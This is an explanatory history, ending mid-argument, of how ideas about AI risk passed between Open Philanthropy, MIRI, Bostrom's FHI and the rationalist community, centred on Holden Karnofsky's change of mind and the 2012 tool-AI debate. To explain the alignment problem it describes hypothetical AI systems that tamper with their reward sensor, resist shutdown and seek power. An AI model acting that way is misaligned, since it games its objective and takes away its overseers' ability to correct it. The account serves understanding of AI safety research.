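# Which way ideas about AI risk travelled between Open Philanthropy and MIRI, Nick Bostrom and the rationalist community

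## The funder, the earlier thinkers and what counts as influence

Open Philanthropy, renamed Coefficient Giving in November 2025, is an American grant-maker that has funded more work on the safety of artificial intelligence (AI) than any other organization. Its staff have also written long, influential reports on when very powerful AI systems might arrive and whether they could take control of the world from people. The self-taught AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, the philosopher Nick Bostrom and a circle of bloggers had been writing about the danger from AI for years before Open Philanthropy took it up. Open Philanthropy later gave grants to the institutes that Yudkowsky and Bostrom had founded. People close to these events still disagree about who persuaded whom.

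### The organizations

The oldest of them is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), in Berkeley, California. Yudkowsky founded it in 2000, with Brian and Sabine Atkins, as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, and it took its present name in 2013. According to MIRI's own chronology, the founders originally wanted to speed up the arrival of smarter-than-human AI, but Yudkowsky came to see, between 2000 and 2003, that giving such a machine human values was a problem. Most of the institute's research then focused on that problem. MIRI now calls for a halt to AI development until someone has solved it.

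In 2002 Bostrom published a paper on the ways humanity might go extinct, and in 2005 he founded the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford. In its first years FHI worked largely on the ethics of human enhancement. The FHI researcher Anders Sandberg recalls in *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (2024) that AI became a main subject around 2011, after one chapter of a book Bostrom had begun in 2009 grew beyond what he had planned. The chapter became *Superintelligence* (2014), a bestseller. FHI closed on 16 April 2024, after Oxford's philosophy faculty decided not to renew the contracts of its remaining staff.

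Two blogs connected these people. FHI started Overcoming Bias in November 2006, with Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson as its principal writers. In early 2009 LessWrong, a community site about how to reason better, grew out of Yudkowsky's posts, and the rationalist community formed around it. According to LessWrong's *History of Less Wrong*, Yudkowsky had made less headway on AI safety than he hoped and set out to teach the reasoning skills that other people would need to help. He also spoke at FHI's 2008 conference on global catastrophic risks. So the earlier thinkers (Yudkowsky and MIRI, Bostrom and FHI, and the writers around the two blogs before 2015) were in touch with one another well before any large funder took an interest.

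Open Philanthropy grew out of GiveWell, which Holden Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld started in 2007 to find charities with strong evidence behind them. In September 2011, Karnofsky described a new arm in *Announcing GiveWell Labs*. It would take about a quarter of GiveWell's research time and consider any giving opportunity in any field, with at least $1 million already pledged. That same year, Cari Tuna, a former reporter, and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, set up their foundation, Good Ventures, which became GiveWell's partner in the project. GiveWell Labs became the Open Philanthropy Project in August 2014. Karnofsky (2014) explained in *Open Philanthropy Project (formerly GiveWell Labs)* that it was a brand and a website at that point, and that its staff still belonged to GiveWell or Good Ventures. It became an independent organization in June 2017 (GiveWell, 2017) and dropped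 the word "Project" in late 2019.

By the time Open Philanthropy last changed its name, on 18 November 2025, it had helped Tuna and Moskovitz give more than $4 billion to causes ranging from malaria to farm animals. Other donors had joined by then, but for most of its history it worked mainly as "outsourced staff for Good Ventures", according to Coefficient Giving's *The Story Behind Our New Name* (2025). One couple's fortune therefore funded nearly all its work on AI. It began looking into global catastrophic risks in 2013, as Coefficient Giving's *Our History* records, and made AI risk a major priority in 2016.

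### The ideas

Four ideas matter most, and the first is the alignment problem, the problem of making a powerful AI system pursue the goals its makers intend. This is hard because the makers have to specify the goal or train it in, and the system may end up pursuing something else. Karnofsky gave an example in *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, where he made the case for the new priority in 2016. A reinforcement learning system learns to maximize a numerical reward. If the reward is the score in an Atari game, the system gets good at the game. A much more capable system, acting outside any game, might discover that it can get the highest reward by tampering with the sensor that reports the reward, and then preventing anyone from switching it off or changing it back. This would formally be a correct solution, because the system was trained only to maximize the reward.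 Yudkowsky's early term for a system without this defect was "friendly"; the word "alignment" came into use more than a decade after MIRI began working on the problem.

The last step in Karnofsky's example, where the system resists being switched off, illustrates the more general claim that almost any goal gives a reason to seek power. Whether a machine aims to cure malaria or to count grains of sand, it will do better if it keeps running, keeps its goal and gets more resources. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro published a version of this argument in 2008. Bostrom named it the instrumental convergence thesis in a 2012 paper, which also set out the orthogonality thesis, that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. If both theses hold, an intelligent machine won't necessarily be decent, and it is likely to behave dangerously unless its designers take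 steps to prevent it. On this point, Sandberg claims only that FHI "formalized many discussions" that people worried about AI safety were already having.

I. J. Good, a British statistician, described the intelligence explosion in 1965, before any of these organizations existed. He reasoned that designing machines takes intelligence, so a machine better at it than people could design a better machine, which could design a still better one. The dispute about takeoff, the passage from roughly human-level AI to something far stronger, centers on how fast this loop would run.

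The fourth idea is the moral claim that reducing existential risks should come before almost everything else. An existential risk is a risk that humanity dies out early or permanently loses its long-term potential. Bostrom made the argument in its starkest form in his 2003 paper on "astronomical waste". If the value of the future depends on how many good lives it contains, and the resources of space could support an enormous number, then every year of delay in using those resources is a great loss. But extinction would lose all of that value. If the future could last a billion years, cutting the chance of extinction by one percentage point is worth as much as starting to use those resources ten million years sooner. Safety therefore matters far more than speed, at least for someone who accepts adding up lives in this way, which many moral philosophers do not.

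### Three answers

One account is that the funder adopted these views from MIRI and Bostrom. All four ideas were in print in some form before GiveWell Labs opened, and Karnofsky, who was sceptical when he first encountered them, later wrote about changing his mind. On this account, the funder contributed mostly careful argument, explicit numbers and money.

Others hold that Open Philanthropy formed its own view, that powerful AI would arrive later and was less likely to end in disaster than earlier thinkers believed, and that its wealth and standing then crowded out their more alarming views. Yudkowsky made this argument in December 2025 in *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*. If he is right, the main influence ran from Open Philanthropy to everyone else.

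The two sides may also never have been separate enough for either to have taught the other. Carl Shulman has been a research fellow at MIRI, a research associate at FHI and an adviser to Open Philanthropy, according to the entry *Carl Shulman* on the EA Forum, a discussion site for effective altruism, the movement that uses reasoning and evidence to try to do the most good. Where a few such people did much of the thinking for both sides, asking which organization an idea came from makes little sense.

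### Four roles

Part of the disagreement is about what "influence" means. Suppose a woman in a small town invents a lentil soup, which she cooks by feel. Her nephew writes down the recipe with weights and times, and halves the chilli so that strangers will like it. The manager of the school kitchens tries a dozen soups and picks the nephew's version. The kitchens serve it to four thousand children, who ask for it at home. Ten years later it is what people in the town mean by lentil soup, and most of them have never tasted the original. The woman originated the soup, the nephew formalized it, the manager selected it and the kitchens spread it, so all of them have some claim to have shaped what the town eats.

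Much the same is true of ideas about AI. Originating an idea means stating it first. Formalizing it means giving it explicit structure and often numbers, which usually changes it a little. Selecting it means choosing it over its rivals, which is the job of a philanthropist who compares causes. Spreading it means making it widely held. One person can do several of these, and many people can contribute to the same idea.

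Seen this way, the organizations' accounts of themselves can all be true. MIRI describes itself as the first organization to work on alignment as a technical problem, which is a claim to have originated something. The Future of Humanity Institute, in its closing statement, claims a part in the "germination" of existential risk and AI alignment, among other ideas. Coefficient Giving (2025) takes credit for having "jumpstarted the field of AI safety and security" from 2015 on, a claim about building up a body of researchers, which is mostly a matter of spreading ideas. But each organization is writing its own history, and only Sandberg shares much of the credit. He acknowledges that on many topics FHI was not the only early actor, and that associates elsewhere did most of the work of building the fields.

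The direction of influence may well differ from one idea to the next. The moral case for reducing existential risk was in print more than a decade before the funder made AI a priority. But "transformative AI" is Open Philanthropy's own term, from 2016, for AI that brings about a change at least as great as the agricultural or industrial revolution. The term defines a system by its effect on the world, while "superintelligence" defines one by its intellect, so a forecast of one is not necessarily a forecast of the other.

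The period also matters because the funding changed. Up to 2016, by Sandberg's figures, 60% of FHI's funding came from Oxford's Martin School, 20% from the insurer Amlin and 20% from private donors. Any Open Philanthropy money that reached Bostrom's colleagues in those years came through a 2015 grant round that it co-funded with Elon Musk, who paid the larger part. Open Philanthropy then gave FHI £1.6 million in 2017 and £13.3 million in 2018, becoming its most important backer. MIRI had received more than $14.7 million from Open Philanthropy by July 2022, according to EA Forum's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, against nearly $900,000 from the next donor listed. Funding on this scale gives an institute good reason to learn what its funder thinks, and there was very little reason to do so in 2010.

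### Tests of influence

Five questions help to sort one kind of influence from another.

1. Who stated the idea first? Publication dates settle this for whatever people wrote down. Being earlier than the funder is not the same as being first, though, as Good's paper of 1965 shows.
2. Is there a documented route from one party to the other, such as a meeting, a hire, a grant or a review of a draft? In the 2016 essay Karnofsky reports meeting concern about AI accidents in "many conversations with people in the field". That is a route of sorts, without names on it.
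3. Does the later writer acknowledge the debt? A plain acknowledgement is strong evidence. Silence is weak evidence, since people forget where they learned things, or cite a respectable book in place of the blog post that convinced them.
4. What changed on the way? Karnofsky's impression in 2016 was that a catastrophic accident did not have a high overall likelihood, though it might be likely enough to matter a great deal given the stakes. MIRI now regards human extinction as the default outcome. Both are talking about the same problem, and anyone who takes over an idea and changes the odds that much has done more than copy it.
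5. Who made it common? This is the hardest to measure, because it depends on what a large number of readers, students and grantees would have believed otherwise.

Agreement is not on the list because it fits every account equally well. Two parties may agree because one persuaded the other, because somebody else persuaded both, or because both looked at the same facts. In 2016 Karnofsky put the chance of transformative AI within twenty years at 10% or more, and gave this as one reason he no longer thought safety work was premature. According to MIRI's own chronology, its leadership grew more concerned in 2017 that smarter-than-human AI might come fairly soon. MIRI attributes this change to trends in the funding and progress of AI projects, which anyone could watch, so the order of the dates is not enough to show that MIRI followed the funder.

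When two groups hold the same correct view, that is almost no evidence that one influenced the other, because each could have reached it independently. If they share the same strange mistake, that is good evidence of influence, but we still need to know who had access to whose ideas to work out the direction. A funder's staff also tend to pick applicants whose views they already find sensible, so grantees would agree with the funder even if none of them had ever changed their mind. The useful evidence is therefore what grantees believed before the grant.

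## What Open Philanthropy's co-founder said changed his mind, 2007 to 2016

The beliefs Open Philanthropy's leaders held before they had any grantees in AI matter just as much, and Holden Karnofsky left a full record of his. In Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind* (2016), he explained how his views had changed on the risks from advanced AI, the people who had told him about them, and whether speculative projects can do good without quick feedback on their results. In the official summary, *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About* (2016), he wrote that he had gone from being a sceptic of AI risk work to an advocate of it, and that this was a major factor in Open Philanthropy's taking it on. Because the organization deliberately gave its leaders' personal judgment great weight in choosing causes, his change of mind largely explains how it came to worry about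 AI.

Karnofsky wrote this account in 2016, looking back, and people often remember a change of mind as tidier than it was. But he also regularly published his conversations, so readers can compare his account with a 2010 blog post, a 2011 email exchange and transcripts of meetings in 2013 and 2014. These records support it on the main points and complicate it on a few others.

### The missing experts

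In 2007, the year he co-founded GiveWell, Karnofsky began to meet people from the circle around Overcoming Bias. He names Michael Vassar, who was president of the Singularity Institute (MIRI's earlier name) by 2010, and Carl Shulman. People in this circle told him about Yudkowsky's worry that a powerful AI might not share human values, and pointed him to Bostrom's argument about astronomical waste as the reason to put existential risk first.

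He recalled accepting straight away that extremely powerful AI seemed possible in principle, that its arrival could matter as much as almost anything that had ever happened, and that nobody could take its friendliness for granted. His GiveWell post *Singularity Summit* (June 2010), written six years before the retrospective account, supports this memory. It said that AI carried "enormous risks and upsides" and that it was a shame so many people laughed off the discussion. He also openly acknowledged a debt, writing that everything he knew about the issue came from reading Less Wrong and Overcoming Bias and from talking to Vassar.

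Karnofsky did not accept that anyone should give MIRI money. Few people with seemingly relevant expertise endorsed its views. He assumed that any important topic would have a community of credentialed people who understood it, and that if those people ignored MIRI, they probably had strong counterarguments they weren't bothering to state. He felt unqualified to judge the arguments himself, so he treated the experts' silence as the most important fact about MIRI. His dealings with its supporters also put him off. They struck him as poor at running organizations, and MIRI's staff thought they might well build a human-level AI themselves, far ahead of everyone else. When he tried out arguments like Bostrom's on his friends, the general verdict was that they "seem crazy in a way that's hard to refute explicitly."

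He also thought many supporters reasoned from the stakes alone, arguing that so much depends on AI that even an infinitesimal chance of success would make MIRI the best charity. Yudkowsky had named this kind of reasoning Pascal's mugging, and opposed it. In the comments on the 2010 post, Karnofsky argued about it with Nick Beckstead, who later worked at FHI and then at Open Philanthropy. Beckstead pointed out that one vote in a swing state has roughly a one in ten million chance of deciding an American presidential election, yet voting isn't foolish. He argued that cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point would matter more than a good election result, so a one in ten million chance of doing that, which amounts to cutting the risk by one in a billion, might be worth paying for too. Karnofsky replied that small probabilities didn't bother him, and that he would pay to avert a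 one in a billion chance of a billion deaths if he trusted the figure. But he had no figure he trusted for MIRI, and couldn't comfortably place its chance of success above any threshold, however low.

The next year he discussed the question with Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and a major donor to MIRI. They spoke by phone on 10 May, with Karnofsky's friend Dario Amodei on the line, and then exchanged emails until late June (Karnofsky and Tallinn 2011). On 18 May Karnofsky wrote that he would change his mind if somebody persuaded him "at the object level", meaning on the merits of the argument, or if there were a broad enough consensus among people who ought to know better than he did. This is valuable evidence because he wrote it before he knew how things would turn out. No such consensus formed, and he changed his mind when he stopped believing that there were people who ought to know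 better.

Tallinn had already offered him that explanation. He told Karnofsky twice that the AI developers he talked to were mostly unaware of the safety problem, and that those who knew of it had often heard of it through MIRI's work. Karnofsky did not address this in his replies. In 2012 he published his full case against MIRI. It included the idea that advanced AI might work as a tool rather than as an agent with its own goals, which was his best guess at what the silent experts had in mind.

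### San Francisco, and more talks with MIRI

Karnofsky moved to San Francisco in 2013 and began to meet more people who worked on AI and machine learning. He got the impression that their colleagues were mostly uninterested in MIRI's topics, or afraid of looking unserious if they discussed them, and didn't necessarily have concrete reasons for dismissing the danger. He says his view of the experts started to shift noticeably at this point.

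Karnofsky was still a long way from agreeing with MIRI. On 27 October 2013 he brought Amodei, then a postdoctoral researcher in biophysics at Stanford, and Jacob Steinhardt, a graduate student in computer science there, to a meeting with Yudkowsky and MIRI's director, Luke Muehlhauser. According to the transcript in Open Philanthropy's *A conversation about MIRI strategy* (2014), he opened the meeting by saying that he had a lot of conversations with the two of them about how bad MIRI's strategy was. MIRI (2014) published a list of the disagreements, all of them between Yudkowsky and one or more of the visitors. Yudkowsky worried, for instance, about an AI that optimizes for smiling faces rather than happiness and fills the universe with them, but Amodei and Steinhardt found failures of that kind implausible. Karnofsky thought that many of the hardest safety problems would be easier to solve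 later, with more advanced AI tools, and Yudkowsky replied that by then there might not be time.

Karnofsky later moved towards Yudkowsky's view of how hard it would be to see how an AI system worked. Amodei and Steinhardt had said that it should not be too hard to examine the internal state of a question-answering AI, while Yudkowsky expected such programs to be opaque at first and only partly transparent later. Karnofsky had guessed that it would usually be possible to see how a system worked, but by 2016 he thought that deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks on large amounts of data, made this extremely hard. He attributed the change to learning more about machine learning and did not mention Yudkowsky's remark.

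Meanwhile, the funder had begun to look into global catastrophic risks in general, and Shulman was one of the first people its staff consulted. GiveWell (2013) interviewed him that September about how likely such risks were, how much future generations matter morally, and who was working on them.

On 16 January 2014 Karnofsky met Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser again. In his summary for MIRI's *Existential Risk Strategy Conversation with Holden Karnofsky* (2014), he explained that they had spent much of the conversation misunderstanding each other. He took "existential risk" to mean something that would kill everyone roughly at once, while they meant anything that makes humanity fall drastically short of its potential. He told them he preferred to speak of global catastrophic risks and thought it a mistake to distinguish these very sharply from existential risks (transcript in Muehlhauser, Yudkowsky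 and Karnofsky, 2014).

Yudkowsky then asked how much money Karnofsky would need to control before he tried to do something about bioterrorism, nanotechnology or AI. Karnofsky said it was less than Good Ventures had. He called existential risks "a great opportunity" and said they did not have nearly enough funding. He objected to people reaching that conclusion by citing "Astronomical Waste", which settles on existential risk as the thing to work on without asking whether others are already working on it. Yudkowsky agreed with the objection, and after rereading the paper he could see why they might all wish that Bostrom had added a caveat. Both sides thought their whole disagreement might come down to how AI would develop, which they still disagreed about.

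So several months before Bostrom's *Superintelligence* came out, Karnofsky was prepared to spend money on catastrophic risks, possibly including AI. He later named this meeting as one of the conversations that changed his picture of MIRI and FHI. He now saw that their key staff did not rely on Pascal's mugging, and that they expected to be able to argue that the scenarios they feared had a probability of at least 1%, or at least 10%. Here MIRI changed his mind directly, by talking to him, about how its staff reasoned, though not about whether they were right.

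That same month GiveWell began a shallow investigation (its term for a brief first look at a cause) of AI risk. Between February and April the staff talked to three senior computer scientists, Tom Mitchell, Stuart Russell and Tom Dietterich, and later published notes of the conversations. Karnofsky and his colleagues wrote that they already knew the arguments for concern, and concentrated at first on why mainstream computer scientists had paid those arguments so little attention. So the question at the center of the 2016 account was one the staff were asking at the time.

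By June 2014, Karnofsky and Alexander Berger, a senior research analyst, disagreed about how promising AI risk was as a cause. In *Potential Global Catastrophic Risk Focus Areas*, Berger (2014) ranked AI third, behind biosecurity and research on geoengineering, the deliberate cooling of the climate. He was inclined to defer to the experts, most of whom seemed unworried, although he had not found a rigorous public assessment by credible AI researchers to support their view. Karnofsky added a note to the post saying that he found the cause considerably more promising than Berger did. He guessed that the experts had neglected a problem where action might help, and he hoped to make AI a priority if he turned out to be right.

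### The reception of *Superintelligence*

In 2016, Karnofsky said that the publication of *Superintelligence* and the reaction to it had influenced his interpretation of the experts' silence more dramatically than anything else. He had skimmed the book before its release and found its message very similar to what MIRI had been arguing without much success, though Bostrom put it more clearly and carefully. He would have strongly predicted that AI researchers would ignore or pan the book. Instead, public figures praised it, and Russell, co-author of a leading AI textbook, agreed that there was a "value alignment problem". The criticisms Karnofsky read did not seem compelling to him, and he saw no AI researcher make the argument about tools that he himself had made. His friends in machine learning also gave him the impression that many of the book's points were new to their colleagues.

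Karnofsky had followed the basic logic of the argument since 2007, but he took the experts' silence as a sign that they had counterarguments he hadn't heard. The reaction to Bostrom's book in 2014 suggested that they had not examined the question. He had learned nothing new about the risk itself, which might still have been small, but he had lost his reason for not acting on the argument.

The earlier thinkers had more influence than it first appears. Their arguments seem to have failed for seven years before respectable opinion succeeded, but that opinion was about their arguments, and they had worked to bring it about. Bostrom wrote the book, and Karnofsky credited effective altruists with a major part in getting people to take the cause more seriously.

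Karnofsky's account makes the turn look sharper than it was. The note he added to Berger's post shows that he suspected neglect before he could have seen how the finished book would be received. Russell's agreement was also partly known by then. GiveWell's *A conversation with Stuart Russell on February 28, 2014* records an interview by Berger and Steinhardt. Russell was already on the advisory board of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, which Tallinn had co-founded, and in June Berger listed him beside MIRI as someone who wanted work to start now. Karnofsky's memory of expecting a hostile reception is also hard to reconcile with the meeting of October 2013, where he and Amodei said it was relatively easy to get people to rally behind safety issues and Yudkowsky said it was hard. Karnofsky may have meant a different sort of person or issue.

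GiveWell paused its investigation when the staff learned that the Future of Life Institute (FLI), another organization that Tallinn had co-founded, was planning a conference on the subject. GiveWell sent people to the conference, which was held in Puerto Rico in January 2015, and Karnofsky counts it as a second major influence. Well-known researchers signed an open letter afterwards, but he thought its wording was too broad to clearly endorse Bostrom's arguments. He concluded from everything he knew by then, including reports from the conference, that his guess about strong hidden counterarguments had been wrong.

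Karnofsky and his colleagues did take the letter as a reason to worry about AI risk, though their argument deserves some suspicion. If the signatories really supported research on losing control of AI, that was a reason to take the problem more seriously. If they did not, signing without a public disclaimer suggested that they had not engaged with the question, which was also a reason to worry. Both possibilities lead to the same conclusion, so it is hard to see how the letter could have counted against the cause. The argument still has some force, since a researcher with a decisive objection might have been expected to mention it.

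By early 2015 Karnofsky believed that the alignment problem was a real risk and that no academic field had the relevant expertise. He also said he knew of nobody who had clearly put more thought into these issues than Nick Bostrom or the relevant staff at MIRI. In 2011 he had told Tallinn that he was struggling to find a way to evaluate MIRI's team. The later statement is about how much they had thought, not whether they were right, but it was still a large concession from the man who had published the best-known case against MIRI.

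He also changed how he decided whom to listen to. He said he would be slower to treat a lack of expert endorsement as evidence against an argument, and would give more weight to ideas that the relevant effective altruists took seriously. He had expected that investigating their favorite topics would move him towards conventional opinion, but it had moved him away from it. This change probably made it easier for later ideas from the same people to reach Open Philanthropy, including ideas unrelated to the original dispute.

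Some of what changed Karnofsky's mind came from outside both camps. He had read a good deal of history, partly to learn how philanthropists had succeeded, and was surprised by how often people had been right mainly by reasoning. His favorite example was Jeremy Bentham, the founder of utilitarianism, who used fairly simple logic to reach positions that many of his contemporaries found repugnant, such as equal rights for women and an end to the punishment of homosexual acts. Karnofsky had distrusted arguments of this kind, including the case for worrying about AI. He now thought they deserved serious attention until somebody found the flaw. He also gave MIRI some credit for improving its operations after he criticized it in 2012.

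### Friends in machine learning

Karnofsky now believed the risk was real, but he wasn't sure the cause was still neglected enough to be a good one for a philanthropist. Elon Musk had given FLI $10 million for research on AI safety, and Karnofsky wondered whether the events that had convinced him had convinced everyone else too. During 2015 Open Philanthropy examined FLI's call for research proposals, decided to help fund it, and then contracted Daniel Dewey to survey the field. Dewey had worked at FHI and FLI and had been a research associate at MIRI, so Open Philanthropy was relying on someone who knew the earlier thinkers well.

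Karnofsky says that over the same period he significantly changed his mind about how soon transformative AI might arrive. *Some Background on Open Philanthropy's Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Karnofsky, 2016) gives the reasoning behind his estimate of at least a 10% chance by 2036. He called the estimate moderately robust, and was highly confident that a thorough investigation would put the chance at no less than 1%. To make the forecast easier to judge, he also defined transformative AI in more detail. An AI system would count if it could do everything human scientists do in developing a technology that goes on to drive a change on the scale of the industrial revolution. It would also count if it were itself the technology behind such a change, as very advanced surveillance or autonomous weapons might be, or if it could do, at a similar cost, most of the jobs people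 held in 2016.

He based the figure much more on work he had followed in detail than on surveys. He thought the best survey was by Vincent Müller and Bostrom, who had asked leading AI researchers when machines would do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person. The median answer for a 10% chance was 2024 and the mean was 2034, but he suspected that the respondents had answered off the cuff. The work he had followed was by Amodei and Chris Olah, then both at Google Brain, and Steinhardt, still at Stanford. All three were close friends he had met through GiveWell and effective altruism. They had been drawing up a list of "core open problems", kinds of reasoning that people can do and that researchers had not managed to reproduce in machines.

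The length and variety of such a list matter because they bear on how close transformative AI is. It is probably far off if reading a paper, choosing a question and designing an experiment each need a different method, since progress would then require a very large number of specialized insights, but it could be close if a few general methods can do all of it. Karnofsky saw deep learning as some evidence that a few general methods could be enough. The best system's error rate in a well-known image recognition contest had fallen from 28.2% in 2010 to 3.6% in 2015, compared with 5.1% for a trained human, and related methods were winning at Go and learning Atari games. Three more researchers joined the discussions after a meeting at the funder's offices. The list was not clearly long, many of its problems seemed likely to have overlapping solutions, and none clearly needed decades of trial and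 error. Taken together, the participants' own estimates implied a chance of 10% or more.

Karnofsky acknowledged that his view rested on many undocumented conversations and that his advisers were junior and unrepresentative. He did not expect outsiders to find it very convincing. He also wrote that he could have settled on a much lower probability if his list of advisers had been longer and more diverse, or if they had given different odds.

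None of the three advisers was speaking for MIRI. On the 2011 call with Tallinn, Amodei thought the concepts of friendly and unfriendly AI would most likely not apply at all to what actually happened, and in 2013 he and Steinhardt argued with Yudkowsky for hours. The write-up of the shallow investigation shows roughly who contributed which ideas. Karnofsky and his colleagues wrote that, to their knowledge, Yudkowsky and Bostrom were the first to make two arguments about losing control of AI. The first was that people dominate other species because of their intelligence, and the second was that a fairly small step in intelligence from our ancestors to us had enormous effects. They credited Amodei with points about governments using AI for surveillance and about the danger to nuclear deterrence if one country expects another to gain a military advantage from AI, and noted that neither MIRI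 nor FHI had made such risks a major focus.

The 10% figure was less new than it looks. In June 2011 Tallinn had put the chance of artificial general intelligence, a machine that can match people at any intellectual task, at 10% or more within two decades, and Karnofsky had answered that this didn't sound unreasonable. Five years later he published the same figure for a target that was, if anything, easier to reach. By then the estimate was his own and he was willing to act on it, whereas in 2011 he had only declined to dispute someone else's, and had thought that narrower AI tools would probably make MIRI's work obsolete in any case. He himself distinguished between a probability that someone guesses to avoid overconfidence and one that survives a real investigation. His advisers seem to have contributed more to his confidence in the number than to the number itself.

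In the companion post on the new priority, Karnofsky wrote that his biggest reservation had long been whether anyone could do useful work so early, because future AI might be too different for present research to apply. The 10% estimate weakened that worry, and so did further conversations about technical problems that researchers could start on immediately. For the first year, he planned to commit senior staff time more than money.

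Karnofsky also looked for people who would disagree. Open Philanthropy requested 35 conversations with AI researchers its staff did not know well, trying especially to reach sceptics. It held 25, mostly with tenure-track academics and senior people at private laboratories. The staff met fewer strong sceptics than they had expected, and most of the researchers had not spent much time on the question. This fits Karnofsky's explanation of the experts' silence fairly well. But a few prominent researchers he expected to be highly sceptical declined to talk, and any good counterargument would probably have come from one of them.

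### How far to trust the account

Karnofsky is a reliable source on whom he met, what he read and what he believed he was weighing, and older documents mostly match his account. In 2010 he announced that he would attend that year's Singularity Summit, the Singularity Institute's conference, but in 2016 he remembered attending the one in 2011. He may have gone to both.

He can't know from introspection how he would have reacted to the same evidence if he had been surrounded by different people. He raised the matter himself, and judged that his changing social circle had been a factor, "though a relatively minor one." He was sharing a house with Beckstead, who had been at FHI, and some of his exposure to other people's views had come that way. His other housemates sympathized with effective altruism but were not closely tied to it. He said he had little social contact with the rest of the community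 but a fair amount through work, since many GiveWell and Open Philanthropy employees belonged to it.

This estimate may be too low. Beckstead had been arguing with Karnofsky about existential risk since 2010. In 2014, while still at FHI, Beckstead was investigating catastrophic risks for the funder on contract and was due to join its staff full-time that December, according to an update on Coefficient Giving's website. By 2016 he was leading its work on grants to support the effective altruism community. Karnofsky had also come to know the friends whose estimates strongly influenced the 10% figure through GiveWell and effective altruism. If they count as part of his social circle, it is hard to call its effect minor. In the companion post, Karnofsky listed among his reservations the danger that he was in an "echo chamber" of his closest advisers and the effective altruists.

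On the other hand, Karnofsky had enjoyed these people's company and style of argument since 2007, and he still remained sceptical for years. Liking them even made him warier of their ideas, because he suspected that he and they both overrated arguments put in a certain kind of language. Friendship was evidently not enough to persuade him, though it may have affected whom he believed. Tallinn told him in 2011 that AI developers had not thought about the problem, but this did not change his mind. His friends in machine learning told him much the same a few years later, and he made it the center of his explanation for changing his mind. Tallinn was a donor to MIRI and hardly neutral on that question, so Karnofsky had good reason to want to hear it from someone else.

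Karnofsky considered whether he should have changed his mind sooner, and whether he had been stubborn or had wanted to keep away from low-status people. He said it did not feel that way to him, and that new observations had moved him gradually. That may be right, but nobody else can check it. It is also hard to infer his private views from his public silences. In the emails that Karnofsky, Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser (2014) edited for publication, he conceded that GiveWell had been somewhat tight-lipped about the value of the far future. He said this was because he found his own position hard to convey, not because of public relations.

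Karnofsky's account also covers only his own change of mind. In June 2014, when he was already hoping to make AI a priority, Berger would still have deferred to the experts. Karnofsky does not describe how Tuna and Moskovitz, whose money it was, came to agree.

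## The 2012 dispute over tool AI: what each side took from the other

In May 2012, four years before Open Philanthropy made AI risk a priority, its co-founder Karnofsky was advising donors not to give money to MIRI. He explained why in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (Karnofsky, 2012), which he posted on LessWrong, where MIRI's supporters would see it. MIRI's leaders replied there at length. The exchange is the clearest early example of what happened when Karnofsky challenged MIRI's thinking.

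Karnofsky had shown a draft to Muehlhauser, MIRI's director. Muehlhauser generally agreed that each complaint was either correct, especially about the organization's past competence, or mistaken but not yet answered by MIRI in clear writing. Karnofsky put this comment at the top of the post and counted it in MIRI's favor. The post became the most-upvoted article the site had ever had, according to LessWrong's *Holden Karnofsky*.

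He did not object to the cause itself. In the same post he called reducing global catastrophic risks a fairly promising field for philanthropy, and said that GiveWell Labs planned to look into it. He suggested that donors who cared about existential risk save their money for other organizations in the field, and promised to try to raise money for MIRI if someone changed his mind about it.

### Tools and agents

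As Karnofsky understood MIRI's case, somebody might build an artificial general intelligence within 20 to 100 years. It would have a utility function, a rule that gives every outcome a score, and would act to get the highest score it could. People would not be able to stop it, so they would have to choose the right function beforehand. He objected that MIRI had simply assumed the machine would act.

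His counterexample was Google Maps, which plans routes far better than he could. It scores many routes by such things as distance and likely traffic, then displays the best one. A driver who dislikes the route can change the settings and get another. The program has no reason to trick anybody into taking its advice, because it isn't trying to bring anything about.

Karnofsky described the difference between an agent and a tool as one of instructions. Both first calculate which action would score highest on some measure, given their data. An agent then carries out the action, while a tool describes it to the user, along with its likely effects and the other actions that scored well. Programmers can choose which to write wherever they can separate the calculation from what follows, and he believed that nearly all existing software allowed this. Even Watson, the IBM system that had played the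 quiz show *Jeopardy!*, could list its best answers with a score for each.

Writers at MIRI and FHI had discussed "oracles", AI systems that only answer questions. Karnofsky thought they pictured an oracle as an agent shut in a box, or as an agent with the goal of being helpful, whereas the tool he described had no goals.

Karnofsky argued that if tool AI were possible, MIRI's theory might not be needed. A sufficiently clever tool could help people work out how to make an agent safe, and would probably make any earlier work obsolete. People could also read a tool's plans and correct the program before acting on them, whereas MIRI seemed to want to prove an agent safe and then switch it on. Karnofsky put the chance that this would end in catastrophe above 90%, even if a hundred of the world's most intelligent and relevantly experienced people had checked the proof. He borrowed a comparison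 with cryptography from Wei Dai, a LessWrong contributor: after decades of practice at proving their schemes secure, cryptographers still find that a proof was wrong or defined security badly. Karnofsky concluded that MIRI's work would most likely have no effect, and that if it had one, it would make human extinction more likely.

Karnofsky had already heard the reply that people would build agents anyway, to gain power or to beat rival teams. He answered that anyone that reckless would not slow down to use MIRI's theory either, so the remedy was security measures to stop them. This was the weakest part of his argument, because it assumed that only people seeking power or racing rivals would build agents. In *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2* (2012), a thread that Paul Crowley started to discuss this objection, a reader pointed to self-driving cars, autopilots, trading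 programs and pacemakers. People let such machines act on their own because the machines are faster or better at the job.

### Yudkowsky's answer

In *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* (2012), Yudkowsky thanked Karnofsky for the criticism and answered only the part about tools. Muehlhauser and Carl Shulman helped him write it. He thought a tool AI sounded safe only because Karnofsky had described it in English, and that the safety would disappear once somebody tried to program it.

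Even Google Maps doesn't check every possible route. It uses shortcuts, and in harder problems the shortcuts help determine the answer. Anyone can check whether a series of moves solves a Rubik's Cube, but computer scientists needed about thirty years to find a method that solves any position in 20 moves or fewer. They had to do research and write new programs. A machine that plans better than humanity would have to do the same sort of work, so it could not just score a list of options.

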